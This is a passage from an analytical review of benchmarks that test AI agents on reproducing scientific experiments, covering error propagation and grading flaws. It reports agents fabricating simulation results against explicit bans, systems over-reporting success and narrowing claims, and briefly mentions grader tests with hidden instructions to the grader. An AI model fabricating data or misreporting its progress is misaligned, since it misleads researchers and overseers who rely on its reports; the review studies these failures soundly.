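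| Task | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| How a material responds to an outside influence | One term lacked a factor of *i*, the square root of −1 | Every entry in the result was NaN ("not a number") |
| Reconstructing a laser pulse | The code left out `fftshift`, which puts frequencies in the right order | The pulse moved 500 femtoseconds, leaving almost nothing in the output window |
| Electrons escaping from atoms in a strong laser field | A threshold condition was reversed | The simulation excluded the main ways for electrons to escape |
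| Structure of atomic nuclei | The agent solved a simplified equation instead of the full set | Some energies were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, with a permitted error of 0.5 MeV |
| Quarks on a lattice | The agent took the symbol *k* for a modern parameter, but the paper used it for a different quantity | The code mixed two incompatible sets of parameters |

NaN is the value computers use for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad value can spread through a whole calculation. NumPy, the numerical library in PRBench's containers, normally gives at most a warning when this happens.

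An agent could have caught some of these faults by plotting its results. An array of NaNs gives an empty graph, and a pulse that has moved out of the window gives a nearly empty one. The nuclear-structure fault was much harder to spot because the simplified equation gave reasonable values for the nuclei's total binding energies and radii. Checking the binding energies would have given the agent some reason to trust its code. Only the energies of individual particles were badly wrong, because they depend on the terms that the agent had left out.

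Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from a strange result to its cause. They also rarely tested a program on a simple case with a known answer. In one task, an agent's scripts finished without an error but produced no data. The paper describes these failures without counting them, so it can't show what share of PRBench's errors were silent.

### Why faulty work earns credit

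A stage's grader usually looks at only part of the evidence. In PRBench, an agent can earn methodology marks by describing the right equations, even if it later codes them incorrectly. This helps explain why agents scored far higher on methodology than on data accuracy.

EXP-Bench's grader could also miss a fault like the absent `fftshift`. The design would get full marks if it listed the right variables. The judge that grades the implementation reads the code without running it, so it might overlook one missing call. Even if the judge caught the omission, the attempt might fail only one of about a dozen requirements. The code would pass the execution check if it ran and wrote the expected files. The conclusion might be the only stage to fail outright, even though the agent interpreted its results correctly.

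A low stage score shows where a fault became visible, which may be a later stage than the one where it began. A developer who saw a low conclusion score might try to improve how the agent interprets results when the problem was in the code it wrote.

The same caution applies to PaperBenchX's optics task, on which GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation. The task was to simulate an edge coupler, which passes light between an optical fibre and a chip. Wu and colleagues use this task as an example of a workflow that runs properly but supports the wrong conclusion. They attribute such failures to mistakes in setting up the model or extracting results from its output. Set-up mistakes belong to the modelling stage, so PaperBenchX's low validation scores probably include some faults from earlier stages.

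### When an agent invents the results

Fabricated results hide faults that would otherwise be visible. Qiu and colleagues saw this in several PRBench tasks. The agent wrote plausible simulation code that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. It then filled the required files with numbers from a simple formula or with values typed into the script, instead of finding the cause.

In one example, the agent wrote a program for the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method for calculating the properties of many interacting quantum particles. DMRG sweeps repeatedly through the system to improve an approximate solution, but the program's sweep function only repeated the warm-up calculation. Instead of plotting the simulation's results, the figure scripts drew exponential curves with decay rates that the agent had chosen in advance. The results in several figures were wrong by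 orders of magnitude.

Errors in this task often started in the implementation. Agents stored huge matrices in full, although the instructions called for more compact forms, and some replaced DMRG with a brute-force method that works only for very small systems. The programs were then too slow or needed too much memory. When agents invented data, these problems no longer showed in the later stages. A plotting script plots invented numbers the same way as real ones, so an agent that writes its conclusion from the plots cannot tell that the simulation failed.

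A clean replay like PaperBenchX's wouldn't by itself reveal that the curves are false, because the scripts would generate the same curves again from the fixed decay formula.

Agents typed in results even though the tasks explicitly banned this, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from their instructions during long runs. This cause is inferred, and an agent could behave the same way if it still had the rule in its context but gave priority to delivering every file. Researchers could repeat the ban late in the run and check whether fabrication became less common. Qiu and colleagues also report that fabrication coincided with very low data accuracy, but this is weak evidence about the cause because invented numbers will rarely match the real ones.

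### Early choices and computing time

A mistake in setting up a simulation can waste hours of computing. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 PaperBenchX runs from each of four models and found that running the scientific software took 52 to 63% of the agents' time. Claude Fable 5 spent 37% of its time working out the paper's experiment and writing the code, the largest share of the four.

Wu and colleagues argue that these early decisions affect how much useful evidence a model gets from its computing time. Their example is an antenna task on which Fable 5 scored 28.9% in 159 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result). GPT-6 Astra scored 27.4% in 464 turns, and HY3 scored 18.1% in 390.

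The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Fable 5 used far fewer turns than GPT-6 Astra, but its score was only 1.5 points higher, and neither agent came close to completing the task. Across all 93 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Fable 5. The models also differ in many ways besides how they divide their time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of early choices.

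Wu and colleagues also found little correlation (−0.14) between the average number of turns and the partial score across the ten models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.71 to 0.54, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction is possible.

### From the plan to the finished paper

In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed specific claims through a whole research project. Their main task came from a paper on decoding movement from brain recordings, using a decoder that still works when the set of recorded neurons changes. They derived ten claims from the paper: four about the method, such as whether the decoder ignores the order of the neurons, and six about experimental results.

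Nine systems each carried out the project twice, from the literature review to a finished paper. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded every run. On average, the systems scored 60.9 out of 100 for design and planning, 42.2 for carrying out the experiments, and 45.7 for analysis and writing.

All three systems tested scored higher overall in separate runs that gave each stage correct inputs from the original paper. This is better evidence that errors pass from one stage to the next than the gap between planning and execution scores, which could also arise because execution is harder or has a stricter rubric.

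Most of the claims failed when the systems had to support them with experiments. In the first run, Opus 5 judged that the systems had met 14 of the 90 claims (ten for each system). These were 13 of the 36 claims about the method and one of the 54 about experimental results.

The main experimental claim was that the decoder beats several standard methods on data from two monkeys and a person. Four of the other five experimental claims also depended on this one, and no system met it in the first run. The only experimental claim that any system met, about the decoder's speed, did not depend on it. This pattern fits the idea that one failure blocks others, but some of the dependent claims also failed for separate reasons. For example, no system earned any credit for testing whether more days of training data improved the decoder.

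The scores below, averaged over both runs and both judges, show how differently a failure can affect the later stages.

| System | Method design | Running the code | Quality of results | Results analysis | Paper writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 88.3 | 68.8 | 51.2 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| DeepScientist | 70.3 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 65.6 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

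AutoResearchClaw and DeepScientist are systems with their own research workflows, both running GPT-5.5. AutoResearchClaw failed at the same point in both runs, first because of a missing import and then because it misidentified the dataset, and it earned nothing for any later stage. DeepScientist also scored zero for the quality of its results, but it earned more than 40% for its analysis and its paper. Some of that credit may be fair, since the rubric rewards an accurate account of a failed experiment, but a reader who saw only the writing score could not tell that the project had no usable results.

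### When a system reports success too early

Jiang and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with the systems' own progress reports. In the first run, the systems reported success on 37 claims in total, while the judge, Opus 5, counted 14 as met. GPT-5.6 Sol reported eight successes and the judge counted three. GPT-6 Astra also reported eight, and the judge counted four. Two other systems reported fewer successes than the judge found.

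Jiang and colleagues conclude that a system's own account of its progress is unreliable. This is true if the aim is to establish the original paper's claims, but the systems never saw the judge's criteria. They wrote their own claims and standards early in the project, so a system could meet its own standards and still fail the judge's.

GPT-5.6 Sol's run shows how a narrower target can carry through to the end. One claim required the decoder to keep at least 60% of its performance with only 20% of the neurons, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested the decoder with 70%. For the main claim, it chose its own comparison methods instead of using the required ones. An accurate description of these experiments in the later stages could still fail to support the original claims.

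A mistaken report of success can also end the work too soon. The instructions told most of the systems to keep revising a claim until they met its standard or had used 90% of their time. Each system had 72 hours, but in the first run only Kimi K3 used more than a tenth of that.

More attempts often didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol made six successive attempts to reproduce the main claim. For one monkey, these attempts raised the decoder's R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) from 0.49 to 0.54, but the system still didn't succeed.

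The judges' grades are a serious weakness of the study. For the first run, the GPT-6 Astra judge counted five claims as met, while Opus 5 counted 14. In the second run, Opus 5 gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra full marks for completing the claims, but also ruled that each had met only three of the ten. The rubric reserves full marks for claims that meet their criteria, so the ratings and the verdicts can't both be right.

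Results were also mixed on a second task, based on a paper about forecasting, where eight systems together met 25 of 88 claims. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex met all 11 of its claims with an experiment plan that scored 30.8, while GPT-6 Astra in Codex met none with a plan that scored 98.1. These figures come from one run and one judge, but they suggest that a good plan does not always lead to good results.

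### From correct results to a wrong conclusion

An agent can also get the calculations right and then misinterpret the results. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave each of seven models three attempts at each of 50 physics problems, 1,050 attempts in total. Each problem set a research question, and the agent had to decide what to calculate and how to check it.

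An LLM judge scored each attempt out of 10, based on 20 criteria worth half a point each. It also rated how fully the work answered the research question, from level 0 (no meaningful answer) to level 4 (a complete answer with the necessary evidence and limits).

Of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8 out of 10, 83 (36.2%) did not give a complete answer. Most of these (55) were at level 2, where the core evidence was present but a central part of the explanation was missing or wrong. This is possible because an attempt can miss four of the 20 criteria and still score 8, and one of those four may be essential.

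The incomplete attempts in this group met nearly all the criteria for setting up the problem and producing the results. They did worse at interpretation, missing 16.0% of the criteria for identifying important features of the results and 20.8% of those for explaining them. The complete attempts missed 2.1% and 3.0%, respectively. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a complete answer, which usually requires a correct explanation.

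Across all the attempts, earlier faults also affected the scores for interpretation, because the judge withholds credit for an interpretation that depends on a missing or wrong result. This rule makes lucky guesses less likely to earn credit, but it also means that a low score for interpretation may reflect a failed calculation. EXP-Bench's judge, by contrast, can pass a conclusion without seeing any results.

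The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the seven models tested. Physics experts agreed with it on 81.8% of the criteria they checked, but on only 75.9% of those that mattered most for a complete answer, so the 36.2% figure is uncertain.

Mao and colleagues illustrate the different levels with three attempts at one task, which concerns the attoclock. In this experiment, a rotating laser field frees an electron from an atom, and detectors record the angle at which the electron leaves. The agents had to find out whether the pull of the remaining ion could explain how this angle changes with the laser's intensity. They also had to test what happens when the pull is screened, so that it weakens faster with distance.

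Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated the angles, then wrote that they fell steadily as the intensity rose for every version of the pull it had tried. But in its data, the angle rose under strong screening, and rose and then fell under weaker screening. The attempt reached level 2.

GPT-5.6 Sol described and explained the trends correctly. But one of its own checks had flagged that the strongest laser field was above the threshold beyond which the method might not apply. Its report didn't address the warning and even described conditions at that field strength as more favourable. The attempt scored 9.5 out of 10 but reached only level 3.

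Before reaching its conclusion, Kimi K3 found a sign error that would not have caused a crash. It had calculated the angle in two ways and got opposite signs. It traced the difference to an inconsistent definition of the angle and corrected it, after which the two results differed by less than a millionth of a radian. It also limited its conclusion to the conditions in which the method was valid, and it reached level 4 with full marks.

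## What changes when some stages are done for the agent

Suppose an agent that redoes whole experiments reaches the right conclusion 20% of the time. It might do much better if it were given correct results to interpret, but we can't tell how much better from this score, because the agent worked from its own results, many of which were wrong. PaperBenchX's conditional rate of 17.4% is based only on attempts in which the earlier stages went well, but this doesn't solve the problem, because many of those attempts were probably on easier tasks.

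Researchers can avoid this selection by supplying the earlier stages on every task. In the invented comparison of Adam and SGD, they would give the agent an accurate file of results and ask only for a conclusion. They can also take the code an agent wrote during a full run and test it on correct inputs. If the code does much better than it did on the agent's own inputs, earlier errors caused the poor performance. If it still does worse than code the agent writes when that stage is its only task, the longer job made the agent's code worse.

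### Removing functions from working code

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, built a benchmark called AutoExperiment by deleting parts of working code. They took four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated, and picked out 85 functions that the experiments could not run without. (A function is a named block of code that does one job. These were 26 lines long on average.)

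The agent receives the paper without its numerical results, the repository with one or more functions missing, and the commands that run the experiments. It has to write the missing functions, run the commands and report the numbers. An attempt passes only if every number is within 5% of what the original code produces.

The paper and the commands define the experiment, so the agent has almost nothing to design, and the software is already installed. With one function missing, the task is close to a test of implementing a small piece of code. The table shows the pass rates with one and two functions missing, and the rate the product rule predicts for two, which is the square of the rate for one.

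| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Predicted for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

Kim and colleagues report a "precipitous" drop of 70 to 90%. But the product rule alone predicts a drop of 64 to 73%, so most of the drop comes from having to succeed twice.

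All four models did worse than predicted, though not by much in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with 94 tasks with two functions missing, so the models passed 9, 8, 9 and 2 of them, while the rule predicts about 13, 12, 9 and 7. Only GPT-4o mini's shortfall is hard to explain by chance. If its true pass rate were the predicted 7.3%, it would pass two or fewer tasks about 3% of the time.

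The shortfall may still be meaningful. The missing functions in a task all come from the same paper, so differences in difficulty between papers should push the pass rate above the product.

However, the mix of papers also changes as the number of missing functions rises. One of the four papers supplies 33 of the 85 functions, or 39% of the single-function tasks, but 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible groups of five. If Kim and colleagues sampled evenly from the possible combinations and agents found that paper hard, the pass rate would fall faster than predicted even if restoring one function had no effect on restoring another. Tasks with more missing functions also have more numbers to match, with an average of 6.1 test experiments for one missing function and 8.7 for two. Every task had the same limits of 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 of model use, although the agent had more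 to write when more functions were missing.

Once five functions were missing, most models had pass rates that Kim and colleagues describe as negligible. This result adds little evidence, because the product rule predicts a pass rate of only 0.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that case.

A test of GPT-4o without the paper gives better evidence that the functions affect each other. With one function missing, it passed 34.1% of the tasks, almost the same as with the paper, because it could often infer the missing function from the code around it. As more functions were removed, it had fewer of these clues, and its pass rate fell faster than it did with the paper, reaching zero with four functions missing. One function is therefore easy to restore partly because the rest of the code is correct, and an agent that writes everything itself doesn't have that help.

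The benchmark also shows the value of going back to an earlier stage. Kim and colleagues compared agents that chose their own next action with a fixed sequence, in which the model retrieved the relevant text and code, filled in the missing function and ran the experiment. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks in the fixed sequence and 35.3% when it could choose. For o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 27.8 to 33.3%. (The results for the fixed sequence fit a sample of only 36 tasks, so they are rough.)

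Debugging probably explains part of the gain, because a crash during execution gave the agent a second chance at implementation. The agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, but 29.1% of runs recovered and produced working code, and 18.6% ended with code that was also correct.

### Taking away the plan

While AutoExperiment keeps the design and removes code, *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes progressively more of the design and leaves all the coding to the agent. It has four versions of each of 60 research tasks in 11 fields. The four versions of a task have the same data, required outputs and scoring. The scores below are averages over 18 pairings of model and scaffold.

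| Version | What the agent receives | What it must newly supply | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | The method, with equations and a full procedure | Code, runs and analysis | 50.91 |
| B2 | The method without the procedure | The detailed design | 29.10 |
| B3 | Only the goal, the data and the required outputs | The choice of method | 26.62 |
| B4 | The same as B3, plus irrelevant information | Nothing | 26.99 |

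These are partial scores out of 100, not the share of tasks completed. Even when given the whole design, the agents lost about half the credit in the remaining stages.

In one task, the agent gets recordings of a pattern that changes over time and has to predict its later state. B1 gives the equation that governs the pattern and an algorithm for solving it, including the formulas for each time step. B2 describes the general kind of equation and recommends several families of solver. In B3, the agent has to work out the equation and how to solve it.

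Every pairing lost points without the procedure, from 13 for Kimi K2.7 in Kimi Code to 28 for GLM-5.3 in Claude Code. Removing the name of the method changed scores much less, from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 2. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a working procedure, and that choosing the method matters far less.

The first half of this is plausible, but some of the 21.8-point average loss may come from missing scientific knowledge. In the example task, B2 withholds the equation as well as the steps for solving it, so the agent has to work out which equation fits the data.

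The small loss between B2 and B3 is also only weak evidence that agents choose methods well. Naming a method helps little if the agent can't carry it out, and in some tasks the data and the goal may make the method obvious. Researchers can't test the two kinds of help in the opposite order, because a full procedure already includes the method.

Naming the method did not clearly help the strongest agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 49.6 with the method named and 51.6 without it, a difference smaller than its variation between runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 45.8 with the method named and 40.7 without it, so it may have benefited, but Zhou and colleagues ran it only once.

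Naming the method also made agents use more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). They averaged 6.9 million per task in B2, compared with 4.4 million in B1 and about 5.4 million in B3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a named method can restrict agents to one approach while still requiring them to reconstruct its details.

ASI-Bench is good evidence that a detailed plan helps, but it can't show that planning and coding are harder together than apart. The score could fall from 51 to 29 because agents designed poor procedures and coded them as well as ever, or because they designed good procedures but coded them worse after planning had used up their time or attention.

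*RebuttalBench* applies the same idea to machine learning. Its 127 experiments come from 74 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026, whose authors ran extra experiments to answer their reviewers. In one version, the agent follows a detailed plan for the experiment, while in the other it receives a speculative claim and must plan an experiment to test it. Comparing the two would show how much a plan helps the agent on tasks much like those in EXP-Bench.

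That comparison is not available yet, because *RebuttalBench* has not fully run the version without a plan. It has also confirmed by running them that 46 of the 127 experiments can be carried out, but has checked only the software and data for the rest. The two versions have separate instructions for the grader, so any difference in results could come partly from the grading.

### The same stage alone and in a full run

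In the most informative test of combining stages, *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a real analysis to do from start to finish, and also gave them each of its seven stages separately. The analysis starts with videos of fruit flies in which light switches on particular neurons. It ends with a statistical test of whether this changes how the flies walk, for ten genetic lines.

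In between, the agent has to:

- track each fly's body through the video.
- convert the tracks to a common scale and position (registration).
- locate 21 points on each fly, such as the tips of its legs.
- calculate features of the flies' movement, such as speed.
- classify when each fly is walking.
- find when each leg is on the ground (gait segmentation).

Horstmann and colleagues set the pass marks by comparison with the scientists' software. Where human labels existed, the agent's program had to come close to that software's accuracy. The walking classifier, for example, had to reach at least 95% of its score. For most of the other stages, the program's output had to match the software's within a small tolerance. Agents developed their programs on a small part of the data, such as 3 of the 44 videos, and the grader tested the programs on the full set. For stages graded video by video,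 a trial passed only if at least 95% of the videos passed.

Four pairings of model and scaffold tried each stage separately, three times. They passed the movement features and walking classifier stages in nearly every trial. Most also did well on registration and the body points, although GPT-5.4 in the Terminus-2 scaffold passed neither. The agents running Claude Opus 4.6 solved the statistical test. Only Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2 passed gait segmentation, which it did in two of three trials. No agent passed body tracking.

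Two of the pairings, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, then attempted the whole analysis in one run, given the instructions for all seven stages. The table gives their average scores. The pass mark is 1.0, but an average above that can still include failed trials.

| Stage | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, full run | Codex, alone | Codex, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
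| Registration | 1.93 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Body points | 1.38 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.25 |
| Movement features* | 1.86 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 1.55 |
| Walking classifier | 2.28 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Gait segmentation* | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Statistical test | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

*For the full run, Horstmann and colleagues graded these two stages with correct body tracks in place of the agent's.

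No agent completed the whole analysis. That result alone is no evidence about combining stages, because no agent ever passed body tracking. The comparisons within single stages are more useful.

When the body-points stage was part of a longer job, Claude Code's scores on it fell by half and Codex's fell by four-fifths. The agents wrote worse programs, and errors in earlier stages can't explain the drop, because the grader tested the programs for registration, body points and walking on separate data that didn't depend on the agent's earlier work.

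Much of the loss came from basic mistakes. In the six full runs, nearly half of the files for the body-point and walking models didn't follow the required format, so the grader couldn't use them. This didn't happen in the single-stage trials, which had the same instructions. Codex's averages are consistent with scores of zero for both models in two of its three full runs. Its one usable walking classifier seems to have scored about 3.4, far better than its average in the single-stage trials, but its one usable body-point model scored only about 0.7.

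The agents also took more shortcuts in the full runs. Claude Code trained its body-point networks for fewer passes through the data, and Codex left out data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), which it had used every time the stage was its only task. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the agents struggled to sustain attention over a long job. Their explanation fits the shortcuts and the formatting errors, but they did not test it against others.

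The statistical test failed for a different reason. Horstmann and colleagues took the agents' programs for this test from the full runs and replaced their inputs. Correcting only the body tracks hardly helped. Claude Code scored 0.53 and Codex 0.33, and neither passed in any trial. With correct outputs from every earlier stage, the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.83, and the programs passed in two of Claude Code's three trials and one of Codex's. The programs had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the inputs.

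For Claude Code, bad inputs therefore account for 0.47 of the 0.53 points lost between the single-stage trials and the full run. The other 0.07 could be due to weaker code or chance. With correct inputs, Codex's program from the full run did slightly better than the programs it wrote when the test was its only task, so there is no sign that the full run harmed its final stage.

Telling the agents how to divide the work into stages made little difference. In six more runs, they received only the raw data and the final goal, and they merged or skipped some stages. Claude Code's average on the statistical test was still 0.47, the same as with instructions for every stage, and Codex's fell only from 0.30 to 0.23. This is consistent with the large benefit of full guidance in ASI-Bench, because the B1 instructions there specify an algorithm, whereas Horstmann and colleagues deliberately described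 each problem without saying how to solve it.

Horstmann and colleagues did find that another kind of help mattered, which was giving the agent a way to check its own work. In early trials on body points, the instructions didn't say how the grader would measure success, and the agents' programs tended to be poor. After they added the error measure and a target, the agents checked their programs against it as they worked. Body tracking had no such measure. In six of the eight trials where the agent made more than one version, it submitted one worse than an earlier attempt, and in four it submitted one worse than its first.

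The study covers one pipeline, with three trials per condition, and uses models from the first half of 2026. Its size limits how far the numbers apply elsewhere. But it shows that a full run can fail even when the agent can do a stage in isolation, either because the stage's inputs contain errors or because the agent does worse work on the stage itself.

### When people supply and check the stages

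In a laboratory, a person can fix a badly formatted file before the next stage needs it. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) adapts ASI-Bench to this kind of arrangement. The agent starts with only the goal and the data, but it submits its approach for approval to a simulated researcher, who can pass on advice about the method. The paper notes that the results don't measure how the agent would perform alone.

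The same applies to figures from real laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

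The 46% isn't comparable with EXP-Bench's 0.5%. The models behind it are more than a year newer, and OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so they can keep for themselves the ones that an agent would probably fail, whereas a benchmark gives every agent the same tasks.

The choice of tasks can also change over time. EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If an agent with these rates did only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth of its tasks to three-fifths, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without the agent improving. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better agents alone.

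The tasks are also smaller than a whole experiment. Monitoring a training run, for example, is part of the execution stage of an experiment that somebody has already designed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' research judgement. The researchers said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, came from people, but that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce important insights for the model's successor.

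If a project consisted of four independent tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, an agent working alone would finish all four 4.5% of the time. In a laboratory, a person can redo or repair each failed task, so the project still gets finished, and the agent does nearly half the tasks on average. For a team that works this way, the success rate on single tasks is more useful than the complete-experiment rate, as long as checking the agent's work takes less time than doing it.

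Benchmarks and laboratories also measure success differently. A benchmark compares each attempt with a known answer, which new research usually lacks. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Counting successes that needed help gives a higher success rate than counting only unaided ones, even with the same agent and tasks.

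### Which comparisons isolate the effect of combining stages

Of these studies, only Horstmann and colleagues' can show that combining stages adds difficulty, because it measured the same stages on the same data both alone and in a full run. They also replaced the inputs, which separates the effect of earlier errors from the effect of worse work.

AutoExperiment could provide similar evidence without new tasks. Every function in a two-function task also appears in a task of its own, so Kim and colleagues could take the pairs in which an agent restored each function separately and count how often it failed to restore both together. Repeated runs would show how many of those failures were due to chance. This method would compare each pair with its own two functions, so the changing mix of papers would not affect the comparison. The overall pass rates only suggest that restoring functions together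 adds difficulty.

ASI-Bench supports a claim about the value of a plan, as would a finished RebuttalBench. To test whether planning also makes the coding worse, researchers could save the plan an agent wrote during a full run and give it to a fresh copy of the same agent. If the fresh copy did better, doing both stages in one run would be a likely cause of the original agent's weaker result. If not, the plan would be the more likely cause.

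OpenAI's figures can't support a claim in either direction, since they don't compare the same tasks with and without human help.

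## How far the near-zero rate reflects the test itself

o3-mini's complete-experiment rate of 0.5% might be low because it was bad at experiments, or because EXP-Bench tested it badly. Some faults in the test would make the rate too low and others too high. The published scores don't settle how large each effect was, but they do set limits on it.

### Time and hardware

Each agent had about 40 minutes and four Nvidia A40 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 2.7 GPU-hours. Six of the 51 source papers need more than four GPUs, according to the hardware requirements listed by Kon and colleagues.

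| Subject of the paper | Hardware listed | EXP-Bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that make language models ignore their safety training | 50 A800s, about 55,000 GPU-hours | 12 |
| Detecting objects in 3D laser scans | 8 A100s | 11 |
| Training language models to be both helpful and harmless | 8 A800s | 9 |
| Splitting the training of a model across processors | 8 processors | 9 |
| Improving a model's reasoning by having it play a word game against itself | 32 A100s | 7 |
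| Finding details in long documents with text and images | 8 processors | 3 |

The 55,000 GPU-hours for the whole paper would take about 19 months on four GPUs. Even a twelfth of that would take 48 days.

Kon and colleagues don't report scaling the tasks down to fit the limit, but some tasks are small. The HEAL task only loads and tests a trained model, and the speech-recognition task trains a tiny network on recordings of two words. Kon and colleagues confirmed that the reference scripts ran, but they don't report how long the scripts took or on what hardware. One fault they report correcting was an instruction in an early task draft to use eight processors, twice as many as the agent had.

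A shortage of processors can't explain most of the failures, though. The six papers supplied only 51 of the 461 tasks. Even if all 51 were impossible, excluding them would have raised o3-mini's rate from 0.48% to at most 0.54%.

The time limit could matter more, since an experiment that needs only one processor may still take days. But an agent can write its plan and code before starting any long run, and o3-mini scored only about 20% on each. Two of the papers, the causal-learn paper and one about measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, need no special hardware. On these papers' tasks, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed one experiment in 24 attempts. That rate, about 4%, is well above their overall rates, but it reflects a single success, and the tasks may be easier in other ways.

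Longer limits are now common. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026), a set of AI research tasks, reports that agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best performance. Agents in PaperBenchX used an average of 5.5 hours, about eight times EXP-Bench's limit. PaperBenchX also included only tasks that its developers' own solutions had completed successfully within the final compute limits. Even so, with much stronger models, only 8.6% of the attempts were complete.

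### One reference solution

EXP-Bench compares each plan with a single list of variables, and the list can be wrong. The speech-recognition task requires one network, and its instructions specify the layers, the optimizer, a learning rate of around 0.01 and about 15 passes through the data. The agent doesn't have to compare different settings. Yet the reference solution lists the architecture, the optimizer, the number of passes and the other training settings as independent variables, the ones an experimenter changes. An agent could reasonably call them constants and still lose marks for misclassifying them.

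Some of the listed failure types also suggest that the test is strict. "Irrelevant procedural additions" account for 7.6% of the design failures and "extraneous factors" for another 3.6%. One such addition was ResNet-50, a standard image network that the reference solution didn't mention. Among the conclusion failures, 7.8% involved extra details, 2.7% a mismatched format and 1.6% a different emphasis from the paper's.

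Some of these may have been real mistakes. The list is also rough, because it comes from the judge's notes, and the judge can mention a fault without taking off marks. The language model that sorted the notes made errors, such as listing "Successful Setup for Performance Monitoring" as a type of failure.

Kon and colleagues had run the code behind most of EXP-Bench's reference solutions, which shows that those solutions work but not that other approaches are wrong. The judge is told to focus on "intent over exact matching", but only when grading implementation. For design, it just counts matches with the reference list.

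We can estimate how much the design grade matters by leaving it out. Only 56 of the 1,414 checked attempts had a working implementation that suited the task, so without the design grade the complete-experiment rate could be at most 4.0%. To count as complete, these attempts would also need a correct conclusion. If each agent's conclusions were correct as often in these 56 attempts as in its others, about eight experiments would be complete instead of three. The true number could be higher, since correct conclusions and working code probably tend to occur on the same tasks.

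Better reference solutions take far more work. For PaperBenchX, an expert wrote the criteria for each task and recorded which alternative methods were acceptable, and two other experts reviewed the result. This took about ten hours per task. Once Kon and colleagues had automated their pipeline, people spent about two minutes per task. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues wrote the criteria with the papers' own authors.

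### Grading the design alone

*PersonaScienceBench* reuses 40 EXP-Bench tasks but asks the agent only to design the experiment. A simulated researcher first approves the agent's approach, then either accepts the result or asks for a revision. GPT-6 Astra then grades the work against a reference solution that the agent can't see. Because the agent doesn't have to run the experiment, a shortage of processors or a software crash can't lower its score.

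A design score measures how much of the reference plan the agent's plan covers. Full coverage wouldn't show that the agent could write the code, or that the plan would give a reliable answer. A good plan built around different variables could score poorly.

The scores also can't show how much models have improved at design since EXP-Bench. PersonaScienceBench lets a simulated researcher help the agent, uses a different judge, and leaves out tasks that involve image processing, a large part of machine learning. Its main results also average the EXP-Bench tasks with tasks from four other benchmarks.

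### Undeserved credit

Other faults could make the complete-experiment rate too high, since mock code can pass the execution check and a guess can pass the conclusion check. But a complete experiment has to pass every check, so neither fault alone is enough to make an experiment count as complete. With mock code, the judge would also have to find that the code met every implementation requirement.

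At least three of the nine attempts with full marks from the judge failed the execution check. The judge may have missed errors in the code, although a correct script can also fail because of the environment.

Some good work may have failed the execution check because of the test's own set-up. Nine of the execution failures, about 3%, involved too little shared memory, a missing access token for a model library or a fault in Docker, the container software. Even if all nine attempts should have passed, there would be only nine complete experiments.

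PaperBenchX's clean replay protects better against made-up results. PaperBenchX also tested its grader on deliberately spoiled submissions, some with results copied from one simulation into another and others with instructions to the grader hidden in the agent's report.

### How often the judge was right

EXP-Bench's judge, o3-mini, sometimes had to read logs and code changes that were too long to process at once. Kon and colleagues split these into pieces and passed the judge's findings from each piece on to the next. This could make the judge too lenient if it missed that a function in one piece was never called in another, or too strict if it marked a step as missing when the code for it came in a later piece.

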